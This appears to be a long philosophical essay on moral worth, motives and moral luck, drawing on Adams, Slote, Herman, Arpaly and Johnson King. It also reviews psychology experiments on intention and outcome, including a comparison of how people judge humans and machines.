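The conflict in Adams's example of a day out also arises when more is at stake. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) asks whether consequentialism estranges people from their own feelings and from those they love. A man who visits his wife only after working out that this would do the most good seems like a poor husband.

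Railton answers by describing what he calls a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who is committed to living in whatever way does the most good but doesn't assume that this means calculating all the time. In one of his cases, Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities, and Juan makes an extra trip to see her because she is feeling low. The fare could have helped pay for a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong by consequentialist standards, but someone who could easily skip it might be a colder person who did less good over a lifetime. Juan acts out of love for Linda, but his commitment to doing good means that he would try to change his way of life if he came to think another would do much more good.

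Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, also from 1984, calls this kind of case blameless wrongdoing. Clare can give her child a benefit or give a stranger a much larger one, and she helps her child because she loves him. On the consequentialist view Parfit is discussing, she does wrong. But things would go worse overall if parents loved their children less, so it would be wrong for her to get rid of the motive she acts on. Parfit thinks she can therefore reasonably deny that she is to blame.

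This defence is clever, but it uses one standard to reach two opposing verdicts. It implies that Clare acted wrongly, and also that she shouldn't become the sort of person who would have acted rightly. Adams worried that people couldn't take such a duty seriously. He preferred to say that an act is wrong only if the most useful kind of conscience would object to it, which would mean that Jack did nothing wrong. The same might be true of Clare, but then the stranger's greater need would no longer settle what she ought to do.

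Julia Driver applied the same test to character. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), she argues that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good results. She denies that all virtues require a particular state of mind, though a generous person usually wants to benefit others. For example, she imagines beings whose children live much longer if someone beats them severely at one exact age. Among these beings, a strong desire to beat children of that age could be a virtue.

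### How greed can come out as a good motive

On the simplest version of motive utilitarianism, a motive is better on a given occasion the more good it does then. Ben's desire for money got a sick man his medicine, so it was a good motive that night. If a kinder courier would have stopped to comfort a friend, and the patient would have died because of the delay, then greed was a better motive than kindness that night.

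Adams anticipated this. He mentions that an industrialist's greed or a general's bloodthirstiness may sometimes, and predictably, do more good than kinder motives would. But he offers these as counterexamples, since most of us would still call them worse motives.

A utilitarian could instead judge a motive by how much good it does on average, whoever has it. But every motive can be described in many ways. Adams imagines someone who wants to protect Henry Franklin. Her desire could also be described as wanting to protect her husband, the head of her government, or someone who has betrayed the public's trust, and these desires don't have equally good effects on average. Ben's motive could be described as a desire for money, which is useful in some places and disastrous in others. It could also be described as a desire to earn money by doing something people will pay for, which is probably useful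 in most places, or as a desire for money without caring what happens to his patient, which sounds dangerous. The theory gives no obvious way to choose between these descriptions.

It is also doubtful that usefulness makes a motive good. Adams compares Martha, who always tries to do the most good and has tried without success to develop other interests, with Mary, who has always had them. Mary's motives have produced more happiness, so a motive utilitarian has a reason to say that Martha has lived less well. Adams says that anyone who still feels that Martha's conscientiousness is better must be reluctant to judge motives by their usefulness. He shared this reluctance and wasn't convinced by any purely utilitarian theory of motives. Nagel distinguishes judging a person from judging how useful or desirable he is. Townspeople have good reason to be glad that Ben likes money, but they could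 be glad of a west wind for the same kind of reason, so their gladness isn't a judgment of Ben himself.

### Judging acts by their motives

In *Morals from Motives*, Michael Slote judges acts by their motives. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks some kinds of overall motivation are simply good, whatever their results. Benevolence is central to his theory, which owes much to the ethics of care, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed around people's concern for one another.

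On Slote's view, the two drivers acted equally wrongly because they showed the same lack of concern for other people. The view is harder to apply to Ben. It requires that a right act not come from motivation "involving malice or indifference to humanity". Wanting a fee isn't malicious, but Ben doesn't care whether his patient lives. If that is indifference to humanity, the view implies, counterintuitively, that Ben acted wrongly when he delivered the medicine.

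Sidgwick's example of a malicious prosecutor, which he took from Bentham, is a harder test. The prosecutor correctly believes that a defendant is guilty, and he brings the case and wins it, but he acts out of malice. Most people would say that he did the right thing for a bad reason. On Slote's view, he seems to have acted wrongly, because his motive was bad.

Slote accepts this but denies that the prosecutor should therefore have dropped the case. If he had dropped it, he would probably have done so because he didn't care enough about the public or his job, and that would have been wrong too. So Slote can explain why a prosecutor who neglects his duty can be criticized. But both options now look wrong, and the prosecutor still needs to know which one to take.

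Slote also answers Ross's objection that people can't choose their motives by saying that they can choose not to act on them. A malicious man who sees a chance to hurt someone can hold back, even if he can't stop being malicious and we are sure he won't hold back. This is a fair answer when holding back is harmless, but it is less helpful to a prosecutor who has to file charges by tonight, has no colleague to take over, and whose only motive would be malice if he filed them and laziness if he didn't. Fink, in *Acting with Good Intentions*, separates two difficulties, that people can't always act from good motives and that they can't always avoid acting from bad ones.

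Daniel Doviak later tried to repair the theory by making an act right if it expresses the best balance of virtue over vice that the agent can manage. This guarantees that the prosecutor has a right option, but the theory may count the wrong act as right. Laziness is usually a lesser vice than malice, so the theory might imply that he should stay in bed and let a dangerous man go free. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* concludes that Doviak's repair and a similar one by J. P. Walsh both fail.

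### Whether looking inward helps

Critics raise the same objection to Slote's theory that Thomson raised to double effect. For example, a woman whose mother has just gone into hospital won't learn about the illness by examining her own motives.

Slote replies with a similar example. A daughter who arrives at the hospital may have no idea what she should do for her mother. But if she cares about her mother, she will talk to the doctors and find out. It would be callous to decide without asking. Benevolence is concern for other people, so a benevolent person thinks mostly about them and very little about her own benevolence.

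This reply shows that an ethics of motives needn't make people self-absorbed. But if the daughter learns from the doctors that her mother needs an operation, that need seems to be why she should agree to it, and the need would be there even if she didn't care. A son who cared only about his inheritance, but had to make the same decision, should also agree to the operation, and he would learn this from the same doctors.

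In *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics*, van Zyl argues that Slote's theory isn't an account of right action, if "right" means permissible or obligatory. This is the most plausible conclusion. The theory could still be a good account of what makes an act admirable.

### An agent with no motives

If a delivery robot has no desires, Adams's theory doesn't apply to it, because the theory is about desires. The utilitarian test applies just as well to designs and habits, and the robot may do better on it than Ben, since nobody can bribe it. The robot comes closer to counting as virtuous under Driver's account. If a virtue needs no particular state of mind, the robot's dependable habit of bringing medicine meets much of her definition. But she was defining traits of character, and it is doubtful that a robot has a character.

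The robot's delivery passes Slote's test only because the robot has no bad motives, and dumping the medicine in a ditch would pass for the same reason. Neither act would pass a stricter test that required a good motive. If the robot's lack of concern counted as indifference, all its deliveries would be wrong, and so would a vending machine's.

The patient may still feel something like gratitude. Smith thought that a sailor who survived a shipwreck by clinging to a plank would want to keep it, and that we would find it unnatural if he burned it for firewood once ashore. But Smith held that a complete object of gratitude must cause pleasure, be able to feel pleasure, and have helped on purpose, with an aim we approve of. Ben meets the first two conditions but not clearly the third, since he meant to deliver the medicine but only for the money. A robot with no feelings or aims meets only the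 first, like the plank.

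## 1979 to 2026: when a right act earns its agent credit

Unlike the plank, Ben brings the medicine on purpose, but most people would still give him little or no credit. Philosophers who try to explain why often begin with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because they are good for business. Barbara Herman argued in a 1981 article that the shopkeeper's desire for profit leads him to honesty only by accident. According to *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023), Pomona College course notes on the article, her point was that he would cheat if he could get away with it.

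Herman thought sympathy had a similar fault. A sympathetic man might see someone struggling with a heavy box and go to help, when the box is full of art stolen from a museum. His sympathy gives him no reason to ask what is in it. Herman concluded that a right act has moral worth only if the agent did it from an interest in its being right, because only then is its rightness "the nonaccidental effect of the agent's concern".

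The museum example isn't conclusive. As the Pomona College notes point out, a sympathetic person can also feel for the victims of a theft, and a sense of duty can mislead people too. Someone might think it his duty to send so much food to a poor country that he ruins its farmers.

Herman's idea of a non-accidental link has lasted better than her example, but "accidental" can't just mean "unreliable". Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand always makes fair dealing the most profitable course. A shopkeeper there who cared only about profit would never cheat anyone, but he would still be honest by accident. Similarly, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel by accident, because the scandal isn't what makes it great. If a town arranged its couriers' pay so that Ben never failed to deliver, he would likewise deserve no more credit than before.

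### Fitness reports and battle citations

People often have more than one motive for doing the right thing. A courier may want her fee and also think she ought to deliver the medicine. In 1979 Richard Henson asked whether such an act could have moral worth for Kant, and found two answers. He named them after the fitness report, which records that a soldier is in good condition, and the battle citation, which honours a soldier for a victory.

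*Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (Banham 2011) sets out Henson's two models of moral worth. On the fitness-report model, an act has moral worth if respect for duty was present and would have been enough to motivate it, whatever else the agent wanted. On the battle-citation model, respect for duty must have been the only motive. Henson found the battle-citation model in the *Groundwork* and the fitness-report model in Kant's later work on virtue.

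The battle-citation model seems to imply that we should be sorry if we enjoy helping people. Henson replied that this follows only if we have a duty to perform acts with moral worth, and the *Groundwork* doesn't say that we do. Similarly, a soldier can deserve a citation even if no one has reason to wish for a battle.

Herman rejected both models. One difficulty is what "enough by itself" means. Suppose a shopkeeper's sense of duty would have kept him honest today even if honesty had brought no profit, but not if he could have made a fortune by cheating. If we consider only today's temptations, he passes the test, though he is honest partly because cheating wouldn't have paid very well. We could instead require a sense of duty strong enough to defeat any temptation, but then we would be asking whether he is virtuous. As *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011) explains, Herman thought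 moral worth belongs to particular acts and virtue to the structure of a person's character.

Her own test is whether the agent acted on the motive of duty, even if other motives were present. She thought duty usually limits what we do for other reasons. Someone who wants a new car may also want to save money, which rules out the expensive models. The wish to save money gives her no reason to buy a car she doesn't want, but duty can give her a reason to do something she has no other wish to do.

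Noa Latham objected that we can't make sense of someone who has several motives but acts on only one of them. According to Ferguson's *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Latham concluded that we must take Kant at face value and accept that duty has to be the sole motive. But acting on only one of several motives does seem to make sense. A judge may be pleased that the evidence requires her to convict a man she dislikes, without convicting him because she dislikes him. She would find it hard to prove this, even to herself, but it could still be true.

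The harder case is a courier who takes both the fee and her duty as reasons to go. Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, argues that Herman's solution covers only the weaker of two ways an act can have more than one motive. Her solution does seem to work better for the judge than for this courier.

### Why Huckleberry Finn might deserve credit

Henson and Herman were interpreting Kant, so they assumed that moral worth requires acting from duty. Arpaly denies this, and her main example is Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery means stealing from Jim's owner. He can't find an excuse not to turn Jim in, so he resolves to do it, but when the chance comes, he can't go through with it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay bad.

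On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time on the raft, although he has never thought it through. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. Jim's being a person makes it right to help him, and it also stops Huck from turning him in. So Huck acts for the right reason without believing that his act is right. Arpaly thinks most of us know someone a little like this, such as a student who preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates.

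She also argues that wanting to do the right thing isn't enough to earn praise. Ron, an extremist, believes that killing people isn't generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he leaves her alone because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does what he ought to do because he thinks he ought to, but he deserves no praise, since his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

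Arpaly argues that a person deserves praise for a right act if she did it for the reasons that make it right, and that she deserves more praise the more deeply she cares about those reasons. Arpaly's example of someone who cares very little is Goebbels, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he regarded as weakness and easily overcame. She supposes that one evening he was too tired to resist his compassion and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he had the same reasons as Huck, he would deserve hardly any praise, because he cared about them so little.

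Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar view. She argues that an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that justify it. She adds that this view has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts that against utilitarianism.

Such a conflict could arise when a woman pulls a drowning child out of a pond for the child's sake. For a utilitarian, the rescue was right because nothing else she could have done would have produced more total happiness. If she never thought about total happiness, she didn't act for the reason that made the rescue right, so it seems to lack moral worth. A utilitarian could answer that the child's happiness is part of the total, so she acted for part of what made the rescue right. But Ben's enjoyment of his fee is also part of the total, so he would then deserve a little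 credit for wanting it.

### Doing right by accident

Johnson King defends a version of Kant's view in her doctoral dissertation, *Trying to Act Rightly*. She argues that Huck's act has no moral worth, because he did the right thing only by accident.

One of her examples is a dancer whose new piece happens to be a perfect rendition of Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore. The dancer chose every movement that makes it a rendition of the poem, but she doesn't know semaphore or the poem, so she performs the *Elegy* by accident. Similarly, Huck is moved by what makes his act right but has no idea that it is right. He is even further from knowing this than the dancer is from knowing what she performs, since he has considered whether he is doing right and concluded that he isn't.

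In another example, Johnson King promises to hear a friend play at a coffee shop at six on Wednesday and then forgets. When the time comes, she wants coffee, and she goes to that shop because it gives 80 per cent of its profits to charity. She has a good motive and does what she is obliged to do, but she keeps her promise by accident. The example shows that a good motive and a right act aren't enough for moral worth. It doesn't count against Arpaly's view, though, because the promise made going to the shop obligatory, and it played no part in her decision.

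The case against Arpaly rests on examples like the dancer. A defender could say that the dance spells out a poem only because of the rules of semaphore, whereas helping Jim is right in itself. Johnson King answers that the rightness of Huck's act depends on background facts too. If Jim were a serial killer on the run, his being a person wouldn't make it right to help him escape.

Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies that once we take conditional reasons into account, people who act for the reasons that make their acts right no longer seem to do right by accident. Huck's reason might be that Jim is a person who needs help, on condition that he isn't dangerous. Johnson King thinks a full list of such conditions would be too complicated to be part of Huck's motive. But people can be sensitive to a condition without thinking about it. A driver who sets off when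 the light turns green would stop if a child ran out, even if she hadn't been thinking about children.

Huck also differs from the dancer in that he would have cared very much if he had learned that he was hurting Jim, while she wouldn't have cared if she had moved an arm differently and spoiled the poem. He may have done something that deserves the name "right" by accident, but it is no accident that he treated Jim as Jim deserved.

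Johnson King can accept much of this, because she thinks people can be praiseworthy in many ways. Choosing the coffee shop for its charity was praiseworthy, although keeping the promise wasn't. She could similarly praise Huck for caring about Jim, but not for doing the right thing. That might satisfy readers who admire Huck.

### Whether it is a fetish to care about doing right

Critics of Johnson King's position think there is something wrong with wanting to do the right thing as such. Michael Smith wrote in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that common sense considers this motive "a fetish or moral vice". On this view, a good person cares about her friends, or honesty, or people in need. If Ana told her patient that she had set out only because it was the right thing to do, he might be a little disappointed. Markovits finds people with this motive cold.

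Arpaly's example of Madame Bovary seems to support the charge. After a love affair ends badly, Flaubert's heroine sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth, but she loses interest when her next lover appears. She is in love with the romance of being good, but her aim is partly self-regarding, because she wants to be a certain kind of person. Someone who really wanted to do right would have had a reason to keep sending the wood.

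Johnson King's example is a soldier in the film *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. Appalled by a massacre by his comrades, he frees a captured pilot. When the pilot asks why, the soldier says that it is the right thing to do, but it would be odd to call him cold.

She also argues that rightness is less special than her critics suppose. An act may be right because it is fair, and fair because it gives the most to those in greatest need. If it is acceptable to care about fairness itself, and not just about the needs that make an act fair, it is hard to see why caring about rightness would be a vice. People can also be as badly mistaken about fairness as Ron is about right and wrong.

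The wish to do right is especially useful when someone doesn't know what to do. Suppose a dying friend asks a question that has a painful answer. Honesty and kindness conflict, and a person who cares about both may also want, above all, to do whatever is right. The charge of fetishism is fair against someone who cares only about doing right and sees the dying friend as just an opportunity to do it, but few people who want to do right are like that.

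### Advice from a stolen phone

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Sliwa holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent did it out of concern for doing right and knew that it was right. On this account, Ron's decision not to kill Tamara has no moral worth. He correctly believes that he shouldn't kill her, but his grounds are so bad that he doesn't know it.

In *Praise without Perfection*, Sliwa uses a case of moral advice to argue against the view that praise requires acting for the reasons that make an act right. Suppose a nurse can't decide whether to report a colleague. She asks a wise friend, who says she should, and she does it without fully understanding why. Most of us would praise her, but she doesn't seem to meet the requirement. Sliwa argues that if her opponents loosen it enough to include people like the nurse, they will also have to find moral worth in some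 wrong acts by unsavoury people.

In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, Sinhababu (2024) agrees that a justified belief about what is right can give an act moral worth, but denies that the belief has to be knowledge. In his example, two people text moral questions to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer. The other gets an answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to give the same advice. Only the first person knows what is right, since the second is correct by luck. Sinhababu thinks their acts have the same moral worth if both follow the advice.

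Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, argues that such cases don't convincingly show that knowledge is unnecessary. But anyone who thinks Nagel's two drivers are equally to blame will find Sinhababu's verdict hard to reject. Both people asked someone they had good reason to trust and did what they had good reason to think was right. The theft of a phone seems no more relevant to how much credit they deserve than a child running into the road is to how much blame a careless driver deserves. If so, some kinds of accident don't reduce moral worth, and philosophers need to say which ones do.

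Johnson King's book *Praiseworthiness* partly reconciles the two camps. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), she calls the opposition between followers of Hume and Kant exaggerated. She now argues that people are praiseworthy both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. They earn extra credit when they deliberately do good by acting on good concerns, and moral worth is a special case of this. She calls her view a partial credit approach because people don't have to be perfect to deserve praise.

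Johnson King, who used to teach in a secondary school, also says that praise does little to motivate or inform people when it ignores merit. This complicates Sidgwick's proposal to praise people whenever it is useful. If praise works only when people think it is deserved, a utilitarian who wants to use it effectively needs some idea of who deserves it.

### Three donors

Partial credit makes it easier to judge mixed motives, but it doesn't help us recognise them. Suppose we could observe three donors in ten versions of a situation where an effective charity asks for £50, which the donor can easily spare and ought to give. In six versions, other people are watching. In three, nobody is watching, but the charity will print a list of its donors. In the last, the donor can drop cash into a box and nobody will ever know.

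Dina gives every time, while Emil gives only when people are watching. Flora gives whenever anyone might find out, because she has always wanted to be admired.

| Donor | Others watching (6) | Name printed later (3) | Untraceable cash (1) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Emil | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Flora | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Flora is much more reliable than Emil, and the charity should prefer her. But she never gives because the money will help anyone, so on all the views above she earns no credit for any of her nine gifts. Emil might be just like her, except that he forgets about the printed list. Or he might care about the people the charity helps, but not enough to give £50 unless someone is looking. He would then need both motives, and Arpaly could give him a little credit for each of his six gifts. On the fitness-report model he would get none, because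 his concern for those people wouldn't have been enough by itself.

Suppose Dina gives from duty but also likes being admired. On the fitness-report model, all ten of her gifts have moral worth, since she would have given anyway. On the battle-citation model, the six public gifts have none, and neither do the three that will appear on the list if the prospect of admiration helps motivate her. On Herman's view, all ten can have moral worth, as long as Dina merely enjoys the admiration and doesn't give to get it.

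Even Dina's perfect record doesn't prove that her motive is good. The ten versions differ only in who might find out. The untraceable gift shows that she doesn't give only to be admired, but she might still give because she believes it brings good luck. Arpaly describes a teacher, Steve, who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. His attendance would normally be evidence that he is devoted to his students, but it would be weak evidence if he had a blind work ethic and would have been just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory.

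A better test of Dina would vary whether the gift does any good. If the charity turned out to be useless, a donor who wanted to help people would send her £50 elsewhere, but one who wanted good luck might keep putting it in the box.

A low score is also compatible with a good motive. Suppose a fourth donor hates to be seen giving and gives only when he finds the cash box, but gives then because people need the money. He deserves credit for that gift, though he isn't dependable. Satne accommodates such people in Kant's theory by distinguishing moral worth from virtue. Virtue requires reliably acting from duty, but someone whose commitment to morality is conditional can still act from duty on a particular occasion, and that act has moral worth.

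Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that neither Kantians nor their rivals can fully accommodate two common views about moral credit. The first is that praiseworthy acts are never right by accident. The second is that a person's credit for what she did doesn't depend on what she would have done in other circumstances. These views conflict because if it was no accident that someone did the right thing, she must have been disposed to do it in at least some other circumstances too.

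The donors suggest a partial answer. If Dina gave because people needed the money, she probably wouldn't have given if they hadn't needed it, and that does seem to be part of having the right reason. We can learn how deeply she cares, and better guess what her reason was, from whether she would also have given while grieving, in debt, or with nobody watching. But she can have given for the right reason today even if she wouldn't have given in some of those circumstances.

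### What Ben's delivery lacks

If Ben acts only for his fee, these philosophers can agree that he earns no credit. He isn't acting from duty, his fee isn't what makes the delivery right, and he isn't trying to do the right thing. He may well know that delivering the medicine is right, but Sliwa requires concern as well as knowledge.

Arpaly, Johnson King and Sliwa would disagree about him if the story were slightly different. Suppose he delivers the medicine out of pity for the patient, but believes he ought to look after himself instead and is ashamed of his pity. Arpaly could praise him as she praises Huck. Johnson King could praise him for his pity but not for doing the right thing. If he instead goes because a trusted friend has told him it is right, although he can't see why, Sliwa can give him full credit more easily than Arpaly can.

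Or suppose that Ben still wants the money but makes the delivery because he promised to. His promise is part of what makes the delivery his duty, so he now acts for one of the right reasons, even if he feels nothing for the patient. Many people who work for pay are probably more like this than like the original Ben. They wouldn't have taken the job without the wages, but they do it properly because they agreed to.

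The original Ben still did the right thing, as Kant's shopkeeper did. *Accidental Rightness* (Van Zyl, 2009) examines a possible argument for making rightness itself depend on motive. If an act is right because of its consequences, or because it accords with duty, then someone can do the right thing by accident, which may seem odd. Ben did come to do the right thing by accident, but the delivery was right because the patient needed the medicine and Ben had agreed to bring it.

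Someone who says that Ben's delivery "wasn't really a good act" is right if they mean only that he doesn't deserve admiration for it, but wrong if they mean that he should have stayed at home.

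## 2003 to 2026: experiments on how people weigh intention and outcome

Philosophers who write about moral worth and moral luck often appeal to what most people would say about a case. Psychologists have studied these judgments for almost a century. Jean Piaget reported in 1932 that young children tend to think a child who breaks fifteen cups by accident is naughtier than one who breaks one cup while stealing jam. Older children and adults give intentions much more weight. But Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) point out that adults still judge people partly by outcomes, sometimes even when nobody meant any harm.

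### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Some participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

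Among those who read about the harmful programme, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the helpful programme said that he helped it intentionally, though he was just as indifferent. Knobe got a similar result from another 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and doesn't care whether this moves his soldiers into the line of fire or out of it. Participants across both experiments gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise, on a scale from 0 to 6.

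The helpful chairman is in much the same position as Ben, and Knobe's participants agreed with most philosophers that such a person earns little credit. Their use of the word "intentionally" is surprising, since neither chairman was trying to affect the environment. Knobe suggested that people are more willing to call bad side effects intentional because they are more willing to blame someone for a bad side effect than to praise him for a good one.

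Only the chairman who caused harm had a reason to stop and ignored it, which may justify the difference in how participants assigned blame and praise. But if Knobe is right, when experimenters ask people how intentional an act was, the answers may already include a moral judgment.

### Burned hands and poisoned coffee

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) avoided this problem by telling participants what each agent believed and wanted. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The story has eight versions, which differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether she burns it. In the versions where she doesn't, her partner happens to let go.

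Cushman recruited volunteers online, 160 for each question. Each read eight stories and answered the same question about all of them. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings came from each factor.

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
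| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

An act's outcome hardly affected how wrong people judged it to be, but it considerably affected blame and punishment. What the person acting believed mattered most for all three judgments. Cushman explains that it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you wish him no harm, but not wrong to serve one you merely hope is poisonous, without at all believing it is.

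Participants also judged an act less permissible when the agent wanted to burn someone's hand. This is awkward for Thomson and Scanlon, though they could reply that the participants, like defenders of double effect, were confusing Jenny's behaviour with her character. Cushman's data can't show whether that reply is right, but they suggest that the habit of judging permissibility partly by what the agent wanted extends well beyond philosophers.

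Cushman also tested a different ending, in which Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up another piece of hot metal and is burned by it. Surprisingly, participants gave agents like Jenny markedly less blame and punishment than when nobody got hurt, though they rated the actions only slightly less wrong.

Cushman thinks people use two mental processes. In one they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. When the other piece of metal burns Jenny's partner, people looking for the cause find that it wasn't Jenny, so they judge her more leniently. When nobody gets hurt, there is no harm to explain, so they concentrate on what she was trying to do.

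Liane Young and her colleagues used a simpler design, which Tsoi (2018) illustrates with a woman called Grace who puts powder in a friend's coffee. The cases vary in whether Grace thinks the powder is sugar or poison, and in which it really is. If she thinks it is poison but it is sugar, she is in Cara's position, except that Cara's patient benefits.

*The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a brain-scanning study, found that people condemned failed attempts to harm others. The right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region active when people think about other people's beliefs, responded most strongly to these attempts. One would expect this if participants were judging the agent by her beliefs, since she had caused no harm.

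Young (2011) describes a scenario in which Grace gives someone powder from a container labeled "sugar". Young reports that people think worse of Grace if she accidentally poisons the person than if the powder turns out to be sugar, even though her intention is the same in both cases. Young describes this as a case of moral luck.

Part of the explanation may be that people infer more negligence when the harm is severe. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found this effect. But severe harm led people to recommend more punishment even after the researchers allowed for this inference.

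### Ten societies

Most experiments of this kind have used participants from industrialised Western societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, compared 322 people in ten societies. Two were Western (Los Angeles and the rural Ukrainian community of Storozhnitsa), and eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers.

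Participants heard stories about someone who hit a person, took another person's bag, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions the agent acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the agent had a reason not to do it. Across all ten societies, signs of intention made the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale about five times as high. The odds were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning the well, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo.

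Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where social norms sometimes discourage people from speculating about one another's reasons. People on Yasawa still largely excused a man who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket he needed to put out a fire.

None of the ten societies excused a man who hit a weak person because he believed that toughening him up was praiseworthy. Participants judged him about as harshly as someone who hit another person deliberately without that belief. Abelard's view that sincere persecutors were innocent would have found little support in any of these societies.

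Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take an agent's reasons into account somehow, but differ greatly in when and how much. They conjecture that the strong Western emphasis on intention reflects norms that developed over the last few thousand years. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that the study had serious weaknesses in its theory and methods.

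On Yasawa, people who consider it improper to guess at someone's reasons may understand that an act was an accident and still leave this out of their verdict. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a 2021 review, describes a later study by McNamara and colleagues that fits this suggestion. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidents more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did, but drawing attention to the character's thoughts influenced them more than it influenced the other groups. Perhaps the islanders can easily take intentions into account but don't usually do so.

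### The volunteer at the shelter

Most of these stories are about harm, but Ben does good. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people are less strict about intention when they praise than when they blame. They blame someone much less for a harm he couldn't control, but they don't withhold praise in the same way for a benefit he couldn't control. Kupfer and colleagues suggest this is because blaming someone may provoke retaliation, while praising him has little downside. People still give less praise for help they think was self-serving.

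George Newman and Daylian Cain found in 2014 that people can judge a charitable act with a selfish motive more harshly than a selfish act that helps no charity. Their participants read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace because he hopes to win her affection. They thought him less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, even though only the shelter was a charity. By the same pattern, people might think worse of Ben for delivering medicine than for delivering shoes for the same fee.

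Judging the man more harshly for helping at the shelter than for serving coffee is hard to defend, because it implies that he would do better to leave the shelter and serve coffee. Participants who read both versions recognised that doing some good was better than doing none. Those who read only about the shelter probably compared him with a sincere volunteer, while those who read only about the coffee shop compared him with other men trying to impress someone. He may also seem deceitful if he lets everyone at the shelter believe that he came to help the homeless, which would be a fair criticism of him but not a reason to wish that he had done less good.

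### The same act by a person and a machine

If people judge wrongness mainly by beliefs and desires, how do they judge something that may have neither? In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Participants blamed the man for switching the train and the robot for not switching it.

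Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, repeated this experiment with 200 people and found a slight difference in the same direction that wasn't statistically significant. They also ran more than 80 experiments of their own, with 5,904 participants in the United States. In each experiment, all participants read about the same event, but some read that a person was responsible and others that a machine was.

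Participants judged machines more harshly than humans in many accident scenarios. In one, a driver swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. Participants condemned a self-driving car more than a human driver and rated its action as more intentional. In scenarios involving discrimination in hiring or university admissions, they judged the human more harshly. They also gave a human more credit than a machine for correcting a biased decision.

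To find a general pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues had participants rate each act for harm (*H*), intention (*I*) and wrongness (*W*), and converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1. They then fitted an equation to more than 27,000 responses. Leaving aside a constant and an error term, it is:

*W* = *B*₁*H* + *B*₂*I* + *B*₃*HI*

The last term multiplies harm by intention, so harm can count for more when the act seems intentional. The three coefficients were 0.182, −0.163 and 0.513 for human acts, and 0.345, −0.168 and 0.303 for machine acts. The table gives the increase in wrongness that these coefficients imply when an act goes from harmless to extremely harmful.

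| Agent | Act not intentional at all | Act extremely intentional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Machine | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, though they call this a simplification. It is a large one, because intention makes a substantial difference to judgments of both, and harm alone explained over 40 per cent of the variation in how people judged humans as well as machines. When an act is unintentional, harm counts almost twice as much against a machine as against a person. When the act is fully intentional, harm counts slightly less against the machine.

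Intention alone explained at most 2 per cent, even for humans. People may still have considered it. Acting deliberately makes a harmful act seem worse and a helpful one seem better, and these effects can largely cancel out in an equation that leaves out harm.

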